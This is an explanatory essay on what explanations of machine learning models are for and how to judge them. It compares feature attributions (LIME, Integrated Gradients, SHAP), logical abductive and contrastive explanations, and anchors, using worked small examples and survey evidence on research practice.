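# What explanations of machine learning models are for, and how to judge them: attribution, logical and communicative accounts

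## What does it mean to explain a machine learning model, and what are explanations for?

A machine learning model is a function from inputs to outputs that an algorithm has fitted to data. Such models estimate whether a bank's loan applicant will repay, or a hospital patient's risk of heart disease. Many of these functions contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by reading the numbers why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain these outputs. Its roots go back to the expert systems of the 1970s, but its researchers still do not agree on what an explanation is.

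### Basic terms

A *feature* is one input variable of a model, such as income or a pixel. An *instance* is one input and the model's prediction for it, such as an applicant's income and employment history together with the resulting rejection. A *post-hoc explanation* is computed after training, without changing the model. The alternative is to train a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, but this is not always possible. The *recipient* is the person who gets the explanation and has a use for it.

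*Faithfulness* is agreement between an explanation's content and the model's behavior. A faithful explanation can describe a bad model. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, give the example of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered to a prediction. On a cancer scan, the map may highlight the hospital's name, in which case it correctly explains a model that is wrong about cancer.

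Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the whole model. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) point out in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* that the global task is harder, since anyone who can explain every prediction can explain a single one. In *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar retells the case of a model of pneumonia deaths that gave asthma patients a lower risk than other patients. It did so because hospitals had treated the asthma patients earlier and more aggressively, and the model had no feature for treatment. "Asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" is a local explanation. A hospital should worry about the global one, which is that asthma lowers predicted risk in general.

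### Five purposes and one loan applicant

People want explanations for at least five purposes: debugging a model, learning about the data behind it, deciding whether to rely on a prediction, contesting a decision, and changing an outcome. Most authors list fewer, depending on whom they have in mind. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) focuses on the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it, or get a different result next time. Molnar focuses on the people who build and use models, and lists the goals of improving the model, justifying it, and discovering insights with it.

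Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant whose recorded income is £30,000. If she wants to change the outcome, she needs to know what to do differently. Wachter and colleagues propose a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar input that would have received a different prediction. In her case, the explanation could be that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She can act on that without knowing how the model works internally, but only if the explanation concerns something she can change. It wouldn't help her to learn that the bank would have approved her at a different age, even if that were true.

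Now suppose she thinks the bank got it wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the difference exact. Let *y* be 1 if she would in fact repay and 0 if she would not. A bank that wants to lend to people who repay should, by its own principles, approve her exactly when *y* = 1. It cannot observe *y*, so it approves her when the model's estimate of her probability of repaying, computed from the feature values on file, exceeds some threshold. An applicant who seeks recourse, the field's word for changing the outcome, accepts that *y* = 0 and tries to change both the decision and the fact behind it. An applicant who contests the decision holds that *y* was 1 all along. (The vocabulary is not settled. Molnar uses "recourse" for contesting a rejected loan.)

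To contest the decision, she needs evidence of error. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, this could be a wrong value in her file, other models with equally good support that would approve her, or a neglected fact about her that would overturn the prediction. The sentence about £45,000 provides very little such evidence. She might argue that a nearly identical applicant got the loan, so one of the two decisions must be mistaken, but the mistake could just as well be the other person's approval. If she really earns £46,000, the sentence does expose the error, but only because it happens to mention the feature with the wrong value. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, likewise find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, and suggest letting people query the model with a limited number of counterfactuals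 of their own. Wachter and colleagues had hoped that a counterfactual would serve both purposes, but the two later papers have the better case on contesting.

The loan officer instead has to decide whether to rely on the prediction at all, and it is not obvious that explanations help with that. Huang and Grote note that the standard way to establish a model's reliability is to test it on data held back from training, which does not require anyone to see inside the model. But some models pass such tests and then fail in use, for instance because the population has changed. Some researchers therefore look to explanations for warning signs, while others think cleaner data and automatic detection of unfamiliar inputs work better.

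A developer who wants to debug the model cares about this applicant mainly as an example of how the model behaves. If asking for a bigger loan raises the predicted chance of approval, somebody may have encoded a variable backwards, and the developer needs to know how far the pattern extends across applicants. An economist who wants to learn about borrowers cares how income actually relates to repayment, so a faithful explanation of an inaccurate model would mislead her.

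### Audience, language and purpose

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) formally defines explaining a model as representing it in a particular language, to a particular audience and for a particular purpose. These three things together are the context of the explanation. "Language" here includes charts and formulas. A model is explainable if it has an explanation that is accurate to the model, is in a language the audience understands, and meets the purpose.

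The claim that regression models are explainable is therefore true or false only relative to an audience. Merry and colleagues (2021) consider a regression formula for heart disease risk, which may serve a reader with statistical training well. A patient who wants to know why his risk is high and how to live differently gets little from the formula unless a clinician interprets it. Even statisticians may not understand a regression with 10,000 terms. New Zealand's primary care handbook instead used colored charts that sort patients into risk bands. The charts are less detailed than the model but accurate at their level of detail.

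The third condition, that an explanation meets its purpose, is the most demanding. An analyst can check accuracy by comparing the explanation with the model, but has to see what happens when somebody uses the explanation to judge whether it meets its purpose.

### What researchers and practitioners do

Researchers seldom specify all this. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that the field has wrongly built methods before settling objectives and ways to evaluate them. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, traces the argument to a 2023 workshop on applications of explainable AI that drew surprisingly few papers about applications.

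To test that impression, the team examined papers from six editions of three large conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, held between 2023 and 2025. They screened abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select papers that mainly claimed to study explainability. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 remaining papers. According to its answers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% tested faithfulness, while 11% formally defined what explainability entails and 11% included a user study.

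The team checked only 25 of the language model's more than 12,000 answers, answering randomly chosen questions by hand and agreeing with the model on 22 (88%). A sample that small is compatible with true agreement anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Even at 88% agreement, the error rate is as large as the two 11% figures. The 77% figure is safer, since errors on that scale would still leave a clear majority. The questions cover only what papers claim, and the sample includes only papers that describe themselves as explainability research. About half of the 617 also claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter about post-hoc explanation, which is the main target of the criticism.

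Other counts leave the true rate of human evaluation uncertain, but in every count most papers include no tests of their explanations on people. When Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the exercise on two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language, user studies appeared in 19% and 20% of the relevant papers and formal definitions in 0% and 4%. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a much lower rate of human evaluation, 128 papers out of 18,254, or 0.7%. That search found only 253 papers that explicitly mentioned human studies, user experiments or something similar, so it may have missed some.

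The team also surveyed practitioners. It excluded nine of the 43 respondents because they used only interpretable models, leaving 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of post-hoc methods. Most questions allowed several answers.

| Question | Answers from the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Goal of the explanations | understanding patterns in data 58.8%, enhancing trust 58.8%, debugging 52.9%, regulatory compliance 8.8% |
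| Method | feature attribution 70.6%, spread over 16 techniques |
| How they checked correctness | expert knowledge 44.1%, sanity checks 38.2%, a quantitative metric 35.3%, a user study 11.8%, no check 23.5% |
| Main difficulties | not knowing how to check quality 44.1%, explaining results to end users 44.1% |

The reported goals do not include contesting a decision or changing an outcome, as the loan applicant might want to, and only about a quarter of respondents had non-experts as an intended audience. "Enhancing trust" is an odd goal because people can come to trust an untrustworthy system, a danger that Gilpin and colleagues stress.

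About three quarters of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues are cautious about this result because people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part, and earlier work had found data scientists enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood. Seven in ten respondents came from academia, and each respondent accounts for about three percentage points. The survey is decent evidence that practice varies widely, but weak evidence of how useful the methods are.

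Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections to their call for foundations. The first is that the field is too immature, and that theory built on broken methods would be wasted. They reply that they want clear goals and evaluations for future methods as well as theorems about present ones. The second is that new methods bring quicker practical gains. They reply that neglecting principles is shortsighted, which is more a prediction than an argument. The third is that deep learning also put methods before theory and did very well. They reply that deep learning could always measure its progress on shared benchmarks, whereas XAI has no comparable way to tell a better method from a worse one. This is their best point, and it doesn't depend on the exact percentages. They do not ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt research on model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding.

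### Three accounts, and a model small enough to test them on

Without an agreed definition, researchers have worked with at least three ideas of what it takes to explain a prediction.

On the attribution account, explaining a prediction means dividing it among the features. The result is a feature attribution, a list with one number per feature, such as a large negative number for the applicant's income and a small positive one for her years in work. SHAP and LIME are the best-known tools for producing such lists. In 2025 Merry and colleagues argued that such a list is not an explanation by itself, because it contains no verifiable claim about what the model does, but they would accept it as evidence for such a claim.

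In the logical account, an explanation is a proof that certain features are sufficient for the model's output. For example, it might show that the applicant's income and missed payment together guarantee her rejection, whatever values her other features take. A minimal set of features with this property is called an abductive explanation. The claim is false if the model approves even one input with the same income and missed payment.

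On the communicative account, an explanation is something one person gives another, and it succeeds if it helps the recipient. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes "helps" precise by writing the recipient's task as a decision problem. For debugging, the action is the choice of a repaired model, and the payoff is that model's accuracy on new data. The developer sees the test inputs, the old model's predictions and the explanations. The value of the explanations is how much better the developer can do with them than without them. An auditor looking for the cause of a language model's bad behavior has a different payoff, 1 for naming the right cause and 0 otherwise. The same explanation can therefore help one of them a lot and the other not at all.

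A loan model is too large for anyone to compare these accounts by hand. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, use a much smaller one. In their notation a model is a function τ from the feature space, meaning all combinations of feature values, to a set of outputs, and an instance is a pair (**v**, *q*) with *q* = τ(**v**). Their example has two features, each 0 or 1, so the feature space has four points. They write the outputs as 1 − 6α, 1 + 2α, 1 and 1 for a number α that the reader may choose, and α = 1/4 gives this two-feature example:

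| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is the output 1 at x1 = 1, x2 = 1. The table is the entire model, so missing information cannot be the reason people disagree about how to explain that output.

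## What does a feature attribution say about a prediction?

A feature attribution gives each feature a number meant to represent its contribution to a prediction. "Contribution" means whatever the method computes, so interpreting the numbers requires knowing how the method computes them. LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP compute contributions in quite different ways, and for the same prediction they can even give a feature numbers with opposite signs.

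### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) rests on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. Take a text classifier and a single document. LIME makes many copies of the document with random words deleted, runs the classifier on every copy, and fits a linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The linear model has one coefficient per word, and those coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define this as a search for the simple model *g* that minimizes

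Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, z is one of the copies, and z′ records which words z still contains. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity in g, for instance by capping the number of words it uses.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' leading example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge. They warn that there may be no linear model that fits well if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the instance being explained.

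The user also has to decide how quickly the weights shrink, which matters even in the two-feature example. Suppose LIME fits its linear model to all four inputs and gives each input the weight ε^k, where k is the number of features that differ from the instance and ε is between 0 and 1. Least squares then gives x1 the coefficient −1/2 + 2ε/(1 + ε) and x2 the coefficient 2ε/(1 + ε). If only the closest inputs count (ε near 0), the coefficients are about −1/2 and 0. If all inputs count equally (ε = 1), they are 1/2 and 1. The coefficient of x1 changes sign at ε = 1/3.

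### Integrated Gradients

For a neural network, a more direct approach is to compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly. But the gradient describes the model's behavior only near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with a single feature, x. Its output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

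Integrated Gradients avoids this by choosing a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, and adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the instance:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-feature model, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

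The straight line from the baseline to the instance is a choice, and a different method can give different scores. Suppose the model outputs the smaller of x1 and x2, the baseline is (0, 0) and the instance is (1, 3). Along the straight line x1 is always the smaller, so it gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0. A Shapley calculation, which switches the features on one at a time, gives each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". They had argued that their axioms single out the straight line, but other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which does single it out.

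### SHAP and the Shapley axioms

SHAP borrows its formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they earn together when every subgroup could also have earned something. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players. A value function v assigns a number to every set S of features, and SHAP uses the model's expected output when the features in S keep their values from the instance. With N for the set of all n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

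φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, the amount by which v changes when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders.

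Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- **Completeness**, also called efficiency or local accuracy: φ1 + … + φn = v(N) − v(∅). For SHAP, the scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, f(x) − E[f(X)].
- **Linearity**: if v = a·u + b·w for two value functions u and w, then φᵢ(v) = a·φᵢ(u) + b·φᵢ(w).
- **Dummy**: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- **Symmetry**: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.

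Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, though it makes them look like a full account of the prediction. If a prediction is 0.25 above the average, scores of 0 and 0.25 satisfy completeness, and so do scores of 100 and −99.75. Linearity is more restrictive. A random forest outputs the average of many decision trees, so linearity requires each feature's SHAP score for the forest to be the average of its scores for the trees. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes attributions as "a kind of forced linearization of the function". If the model is already linear, with weights wᵢ and independent features, the SHAP score for feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]).

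### SHAP scores in the two-feature example

Assume that the four inputs of the two-feature example are equally likely. The instance is x1 = 1, x2 = 1, with output 1.

| Features held at 1 | Inputs in the average | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 3/4 |
| x1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 |
| x2 | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 5/4 |
| x1 and x2 | (1, 1) | 1 |

With two features there are two orders, so each score is the average of two differences:

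φ1 = ½ [(1 − 3/4) + (1 − 5/4)] = 0

φ2 = ½ [(5/4 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] = 1/4

The output is 1/4 higher than the model's average output, and SHAP attributes all of that difference to x2. Learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output by 1/2 if nothing else about the input is known, but doesn't change it if x1 = 1 is already known. The average of these two changes is 1/4. Learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second, so its average is 0.

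The score of 0 for x1 comes from two effects that cancel, so it doesn't mean that the model ignores x1. (Létoffé and colleagues use models like this one to argue that SHAP misranks features.) The 1/4 also doesn't predict what would happen if x2 changed, since the output would still be 1 with x2 = 0.

### Choices that the axioms do not settle

Shapley's theorem determines the scores once a value function is chosen, but not which value function to use. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result is meaningless as a defense of any particular attribution, because different value functions give very different scores. The two-feature example supports their conclusion. Every row below is a correct Shapley calculation for the same model and instance.

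| What stands in for an absent feature | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| its value in the baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| its value in the baseline (0, 1) | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| a random value, all four inputs equally likely | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| a random value, with x2 = 1 three times out of four | −1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| a random value drawn independently, in data where x1 always equals x2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
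| a value that fits the known feature, in the same data | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

The first two rows compare the instance with a single baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that SHAP scores are averages of such single-baseline scores when features are independent. The 0 for x1 in the third row is the average of 1/2, −1/2, 0 and 0, one for each possible baseline.

The right baseline can make an attribution more useful. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest one that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as her age, so that only features she can change get a score. But tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point to use as a baseline, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), and switching from zero to the mean or the median can fundamentally alter the attribution. Averaging over a reference distribution doesn't solve the problem, because the distribution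 also has to be chosen. Some software saves time by replacing the training data with a few cluster centers, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that the resulting scores may not even approximate the original ones, because they are computed from a different distribution.

The last two rows of the table differ in how they treat correlation, which has caused the longest dispute. The marginal value function, also called interventional, draws absent features from their overall distribution, regardless of the values of the known ones. The conditional value function draws them only from inputs that share the known values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues against the conditional version using the example of a model that outputs x1 and ignores x2. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, x2 reveals x1, and at (1,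 1) conditional SHAP gives x2 a score of 1/4, while marginal SHAP gives it 0. The dummy axiom does not prevent this because it applies to the value function v, and the conditional v depends on x2 even though the model does not.

The marginal version also has a drawback. It feeds the model combinations of feature values that never occur, such as x1 = 0 with x2 = 1 in the same data, so the scores depend partly on how the model behaves on inputs that nobody will use it for.

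Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and support each side with one experiment. In the first, they trained a linear model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced the top-ranked values with the features' averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal scores. This result was almost inevitable, because for a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change in output from replacing a feature with its average.

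Their second, more informative experiment used real gene-expression data from leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit over the whole group. A biologist looking for genes to test would want that, but a loan applicant who needs to know which inputs change the bank model's output would not.

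Researchers have not settled on a default. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls the marginal version dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, default to the marginal version. Someone who receives a list of "SHAP values" without further details therefore can't be sure what the values measure. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions, a point that impossibility theorems reinforce, and asks authors to report theirs. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank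 correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Credit for a feature unrelated to the outcome

Even with a fixed value function, a score can surprise the person reading it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a model with two features and a target y that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is the target plus noise, x1 = y + η, and the second is the noise alone, x2 = η. For example, one sensor might pick up a signal and a background hum, while another picks up only the hum. The model x1 − x2 subtracts the hum and recovers y perfectly, yet x2 is statistically independent of y. A feature like x2, which improves predictions without being informative by itself, is called a suppressor variable.

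Suppose the hum is also −1 or 1 with equal probability, and take an instance with y = 1 and η = −1. Then x1 = 0, x2 = −1 and the output is 1. Both features average 0, so marginal SHAP gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1, attributing the entire output to the feature that is unrelated to the target. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores, and LIME gives coefficients of 1 and −1, since the model is linear. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/2, because neither value alone gives any information about y.

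Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a version with normally distributed noise and found that all these methods give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. The model's weight on the suppressor can be more than twice its weight on the informative feature. Some other methods give the suppressor a score of zero. One scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is zero here because the output is y and the hum is independent of y.

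Suppressors can arise in ordinary prediction problems. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is high. Age then gets an attribution score although it has no statistical relation to the disease.

### An error, or a true report about the model?

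The score for x2 accurately describes the function x1 − x2. Changing x2 to 1 while x1 stays at 0 lowers the output from 1 to −1. A developer who removed x2 as irrelevant would cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%, because x1 = 0 in half of all instances, and x1 alone allows only a guess there.

The score is misleading when the recipient takes it as evidence that x2 and the target are related. Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of attributions depend on this reading. In the flu example, the doctor is meant to check whether the highlighted symptoms make medical sense. If the list included a suppressor such as age, a doctor who knew that age was unrelated to the disease might reject a good model, and one who didn't know might wrongly conclude that they were related. A regulator who finds a high score for gender in a hiring model faces a similar problem, since the model may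 be using gender to remove its influence from another feature. Likewise, *Feature salience* (2026) notes that attributions alone cannot show whether an image model uses a watermark as a shortcut or subtracts it as a nuisance.

Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to building methods before settling objectives, a habit Moshkovitz and colleagues also criticize. They observe that the LIME paper never defines which features are correct to highlight, so importance is whatever the algorithm outputs, and the output cannot be wrong. Axioms such as dummy are useful sanity checks, but they do not define a correct explanation either. A common test is to delete a highly scored feature and see whether the model's performance drops, but this test would count the score for x2 as a success. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with what a particular user needs to know, turn that into a formal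 problem with a criterion of correctness, and only then design a method and test it on artificial data with known answers.

They propose such a criterion, the statistical association property, which allows a feature a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They present it as necessary for diagnosing models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions.

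The general demand is convincing, but the statistical association property is too strict when features interact. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) constructs a target that is positive when two hidden signals have the same sign and negative otherwise. Features x1 and x2 each contain one of the signals plus some noise, and x3 contains only the noise. The paper's method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model near the instance, as LIME does, but then scores each feature by how it varies with that model's output in nearby data. It correctly gives x3 a score of about zero and credits x1 and x2. Yet neither x1 nor x2 is associated with the target by itself, because each signal is useless without the other. Taken literally, the property would therefore forbid crediting them too.

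Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition treats features one at a time and that non-linear cases need more work. Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different notions of correctness, and give the example of a developer who wants to find every feature the model uses in order to remove the rest. A score of zero for the hum would be wrong for that developer's purpose.

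### Changing an input and changing the world

Overwriting x2 changed a number that the model receives, but not the hum itself. If the hum rises from −1 to 1, x1 rises from 0 to 2 along with x2, and the output x1 − x2 stays at 1. The target does not change in either case.

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal SHAP as causal because drawing the absent features independently of the present ones corresponds to setting some of the model's inputs by hand. The causal system they mean is the computer program, whose inputs cause its output. They distinguish this program from the real things its inputs describe, and make no claim about causes among those things.

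SHAP and LIME account for the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction. A causal effect in the world is the difference between what would happen to the target if somebody intervened and what would happen otherwise. *CAS* (2026) points out that a feature may predict an outcome well without causing it, because it is a proxy for the cause or a consequence of the outcome, and that an effective intervention may have little predictive importance.

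Some methods try to bring attributions closer to causal effects in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces the value function with one that follows the causal relations between features, so that a feature also gets credit for its effects through other features. The method can then split a feature's total attribution into direct and indirect parts. This requires at least partial knowledge of which features cause which, which can't be obtained from the model. The attributions also still measure effects on the prediction. For example, a treatment that relieves a symptom can lower a patient's predicted risk without changing the disease.

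## What does a logical explanation guarantee?

SHAP gives x2 a score of 1/4 in the two-feature example, even though changing x2 would leave the output at 1. Someone who wants to know which features guarantee the prediction needs the logical account's proof of sufficiency. In Carl Hempel's deductive model of scientific explanation, the thing explained also follows logically from the explanation.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

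Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, surveys the field and states its two central definitions. Let κ(x) be the model's output for an input x, and let v be the input whose prediction needs explaining. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every input x: if x agrees with v on all features in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The set of all features always passes this test, so sufficiency alone is a weak requirement. An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature. Some researchers call it a sufficient reason.

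An abductive explanation answers the question "why this prediction?" A *contrastive explanation* answers "why not a different one?" It is a minimal set C of features such that

there is an input x that agrees with v on all features outside C and has κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

The abductive definition sets a condition on every input that matches v on S, while the contrastive one requires only one input to meet its condition.

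In the two-feature example, fixing x1 = 1 leaves the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the output is 1 for both. Fixing only x2 = 1 isn't enough, because the output at (0, 1) is 3/2. The only abductive explanation is therefore {1}, where 1 stands for feature x1. Changing x1 alone changes the output and changing x2 alone does not, so {1} is also the only contrastive explanation. A *relevant feature* is one that occurs in at least one abductive explanation, so only x1 is relevant here.

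These results assume that any change in the output counts as a different prediction. For models with numerical outputs, Marques-Silva introduces a tolerance δ and treats two outputs as the same if they differ by at most δ. With δ = 1/2, the output 3/2 counts as the same as 1, so fixing x2 = 1 also becomes sufficient, which makes x2 relevant. The recipient therefore needs to know the tolerance to interpret an explanation of a numerical prediction.

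### Why each family determines the other

An instance can have several explanations of each kind. For example, a model might have three features, each 0 or 1, and output 1 when x1 = 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the instance (1, 1, 1), it outputs 1.

| Features fixed at 1 | An input with output 0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | not sufficient |
| x1 | (1, 0, 0) | not sufficient |
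| x2 | (0, 1, 0) | not sufficient |
| x3 | (0, 0, 1) | not sufficient |
| x2 and x3 | (0, 1, 1) | not sufficient |
| x1 and x2 | none | abductive explanation |
| x1 and x3 | none | abductive explanation |
| all three | none | sufficient, but not minimal |

The abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Changing x1 alone is enough to change the output. Changing only x2 or only x3 does not change it, but changing both does. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1} and {2, 3}.

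A set *hits* a family of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them. To hit both {1} and {2, 3}, a set must contain 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which are the abductive explanations. To hit both {1, 2} and {1, 3}, a set must contain either 1, or both 2 and 3, so the minimal hitting sets are the contrastive explanations, {1} and {2, 3}.

A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Suppose a sufficient set S shared no feature with some contrastive explanation C. Then changing only the features in C could change the prediction while every feature in S kept its value, so S would not be sufficient. Conversely, suppose S shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. Then the features outside S contain no contrastive explanation, so no change to them alters the prediction,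 and S is sufficient. Raymond Reiter proved the original version of this result in 1987, for the diagnosis of faulty systems.

A program that has found some contrastive explanations can use the duality to list both families, since every abductive explanation must contain a feature from each contrastive one. The duality also means that the relevant features are the same for both families. All three features are relevant here, and x1 is also *necessary*, since it occurs in every abductive explanation.

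### Finding one explanation

A model with n features has 2ⁿ sets of features, far too many to check one by one. The deletion algorithm needs only n checks. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free each one in turn. If the prediction could then change, the feature goes back into the set. On the three-feature example it runs as follows:

| Fixed so far | Try to free | Question | Answer | Result |
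|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | Is there an input with x2 = x3 = 1 and output 0? | yes, (0, 1, 1) | x1 stays |
| x1, x2, x3 | x2 | Is there an input with x1 = x3 = 1 and output 0? | no | x2 goes |
| x1, x3 | x3 | Is there an input with x1 = 1 and output 0? | yes, (1, 0, 0) | x3 stays |

The result is {1, 3}. Trying x3 before x2 would have produced {1, 2}. One pass is enough because freeing more features can only add counterexamples, so a feature that had to stay fixed at an early step still has to stay fixed at the end.

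For larger models, a SAT solver answers the questions. This is a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. With y for the output, the formula in the first row is

(y ↔ x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3)) ∧ x2 ∧ x3 ∧ ¬y

The first bracket describes the model, the next two terms fix x2 and x3, and the last requires a different output. A satisfying assignment is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that there is none, the feature can be dropped from the explanation. A neural network verifier can do the same job. It takes the network, a range for each feature and an unwanted output, and either finds an input within those ranges that produces this output or certifies that none exists.

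A person can follow the whole proof when the model is small. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) describes six small decision trees that sort irises into three species. Each species has two trees, and the model picks the species with the highest total score. It classifies a flower with a petal length of 1.4 as setosa. Fixing this measurement fixes the total for setosa at 0.723 and the total for virginica at −0.416. The total for versicolor depends on the other measurements but cannot exceed 0.641, so petal length alone guarantees the prediction.

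*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that an abductive explanation of a classifier guarantees only the predicted class. For the actual flower, setosa leads versicolor by 1.13. If petal length is fixed and the other measurements vary, the lead can shrink to 0.08, but the explanation still holds because the predicted class is still setosa.

### Anchors and counterfactual explanations

Two popular kinds of explanation resemble logical explanations but guarantee less. One is the *anchor*, which the makers of LIME proposed in 2018. An anchor is a rule that the instance satisfies and under which the prediction stays the same with high probability. In the three-feature example, the rule x1 = 1 preserves the output in three cases out of four if all inputs are equally likely. It would therefore be an anchor at a 70% threshold, even though (1, 0, 0) is a counterexample.

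Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, tested how often anchors are sufficient. They used neural networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and allowed only limited changes to the pixels outside the anchor. Over 100 images, the anchors were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the signs. Anchors are defined in terms of probability, so these results don't show that they fail by their own definition, but a recipient who reads one as a guarantee will usually be wrong. Anchors were faster to compute, taking about a second or less per image, whereas explanations with a proof took between two minutes and almost three hours.

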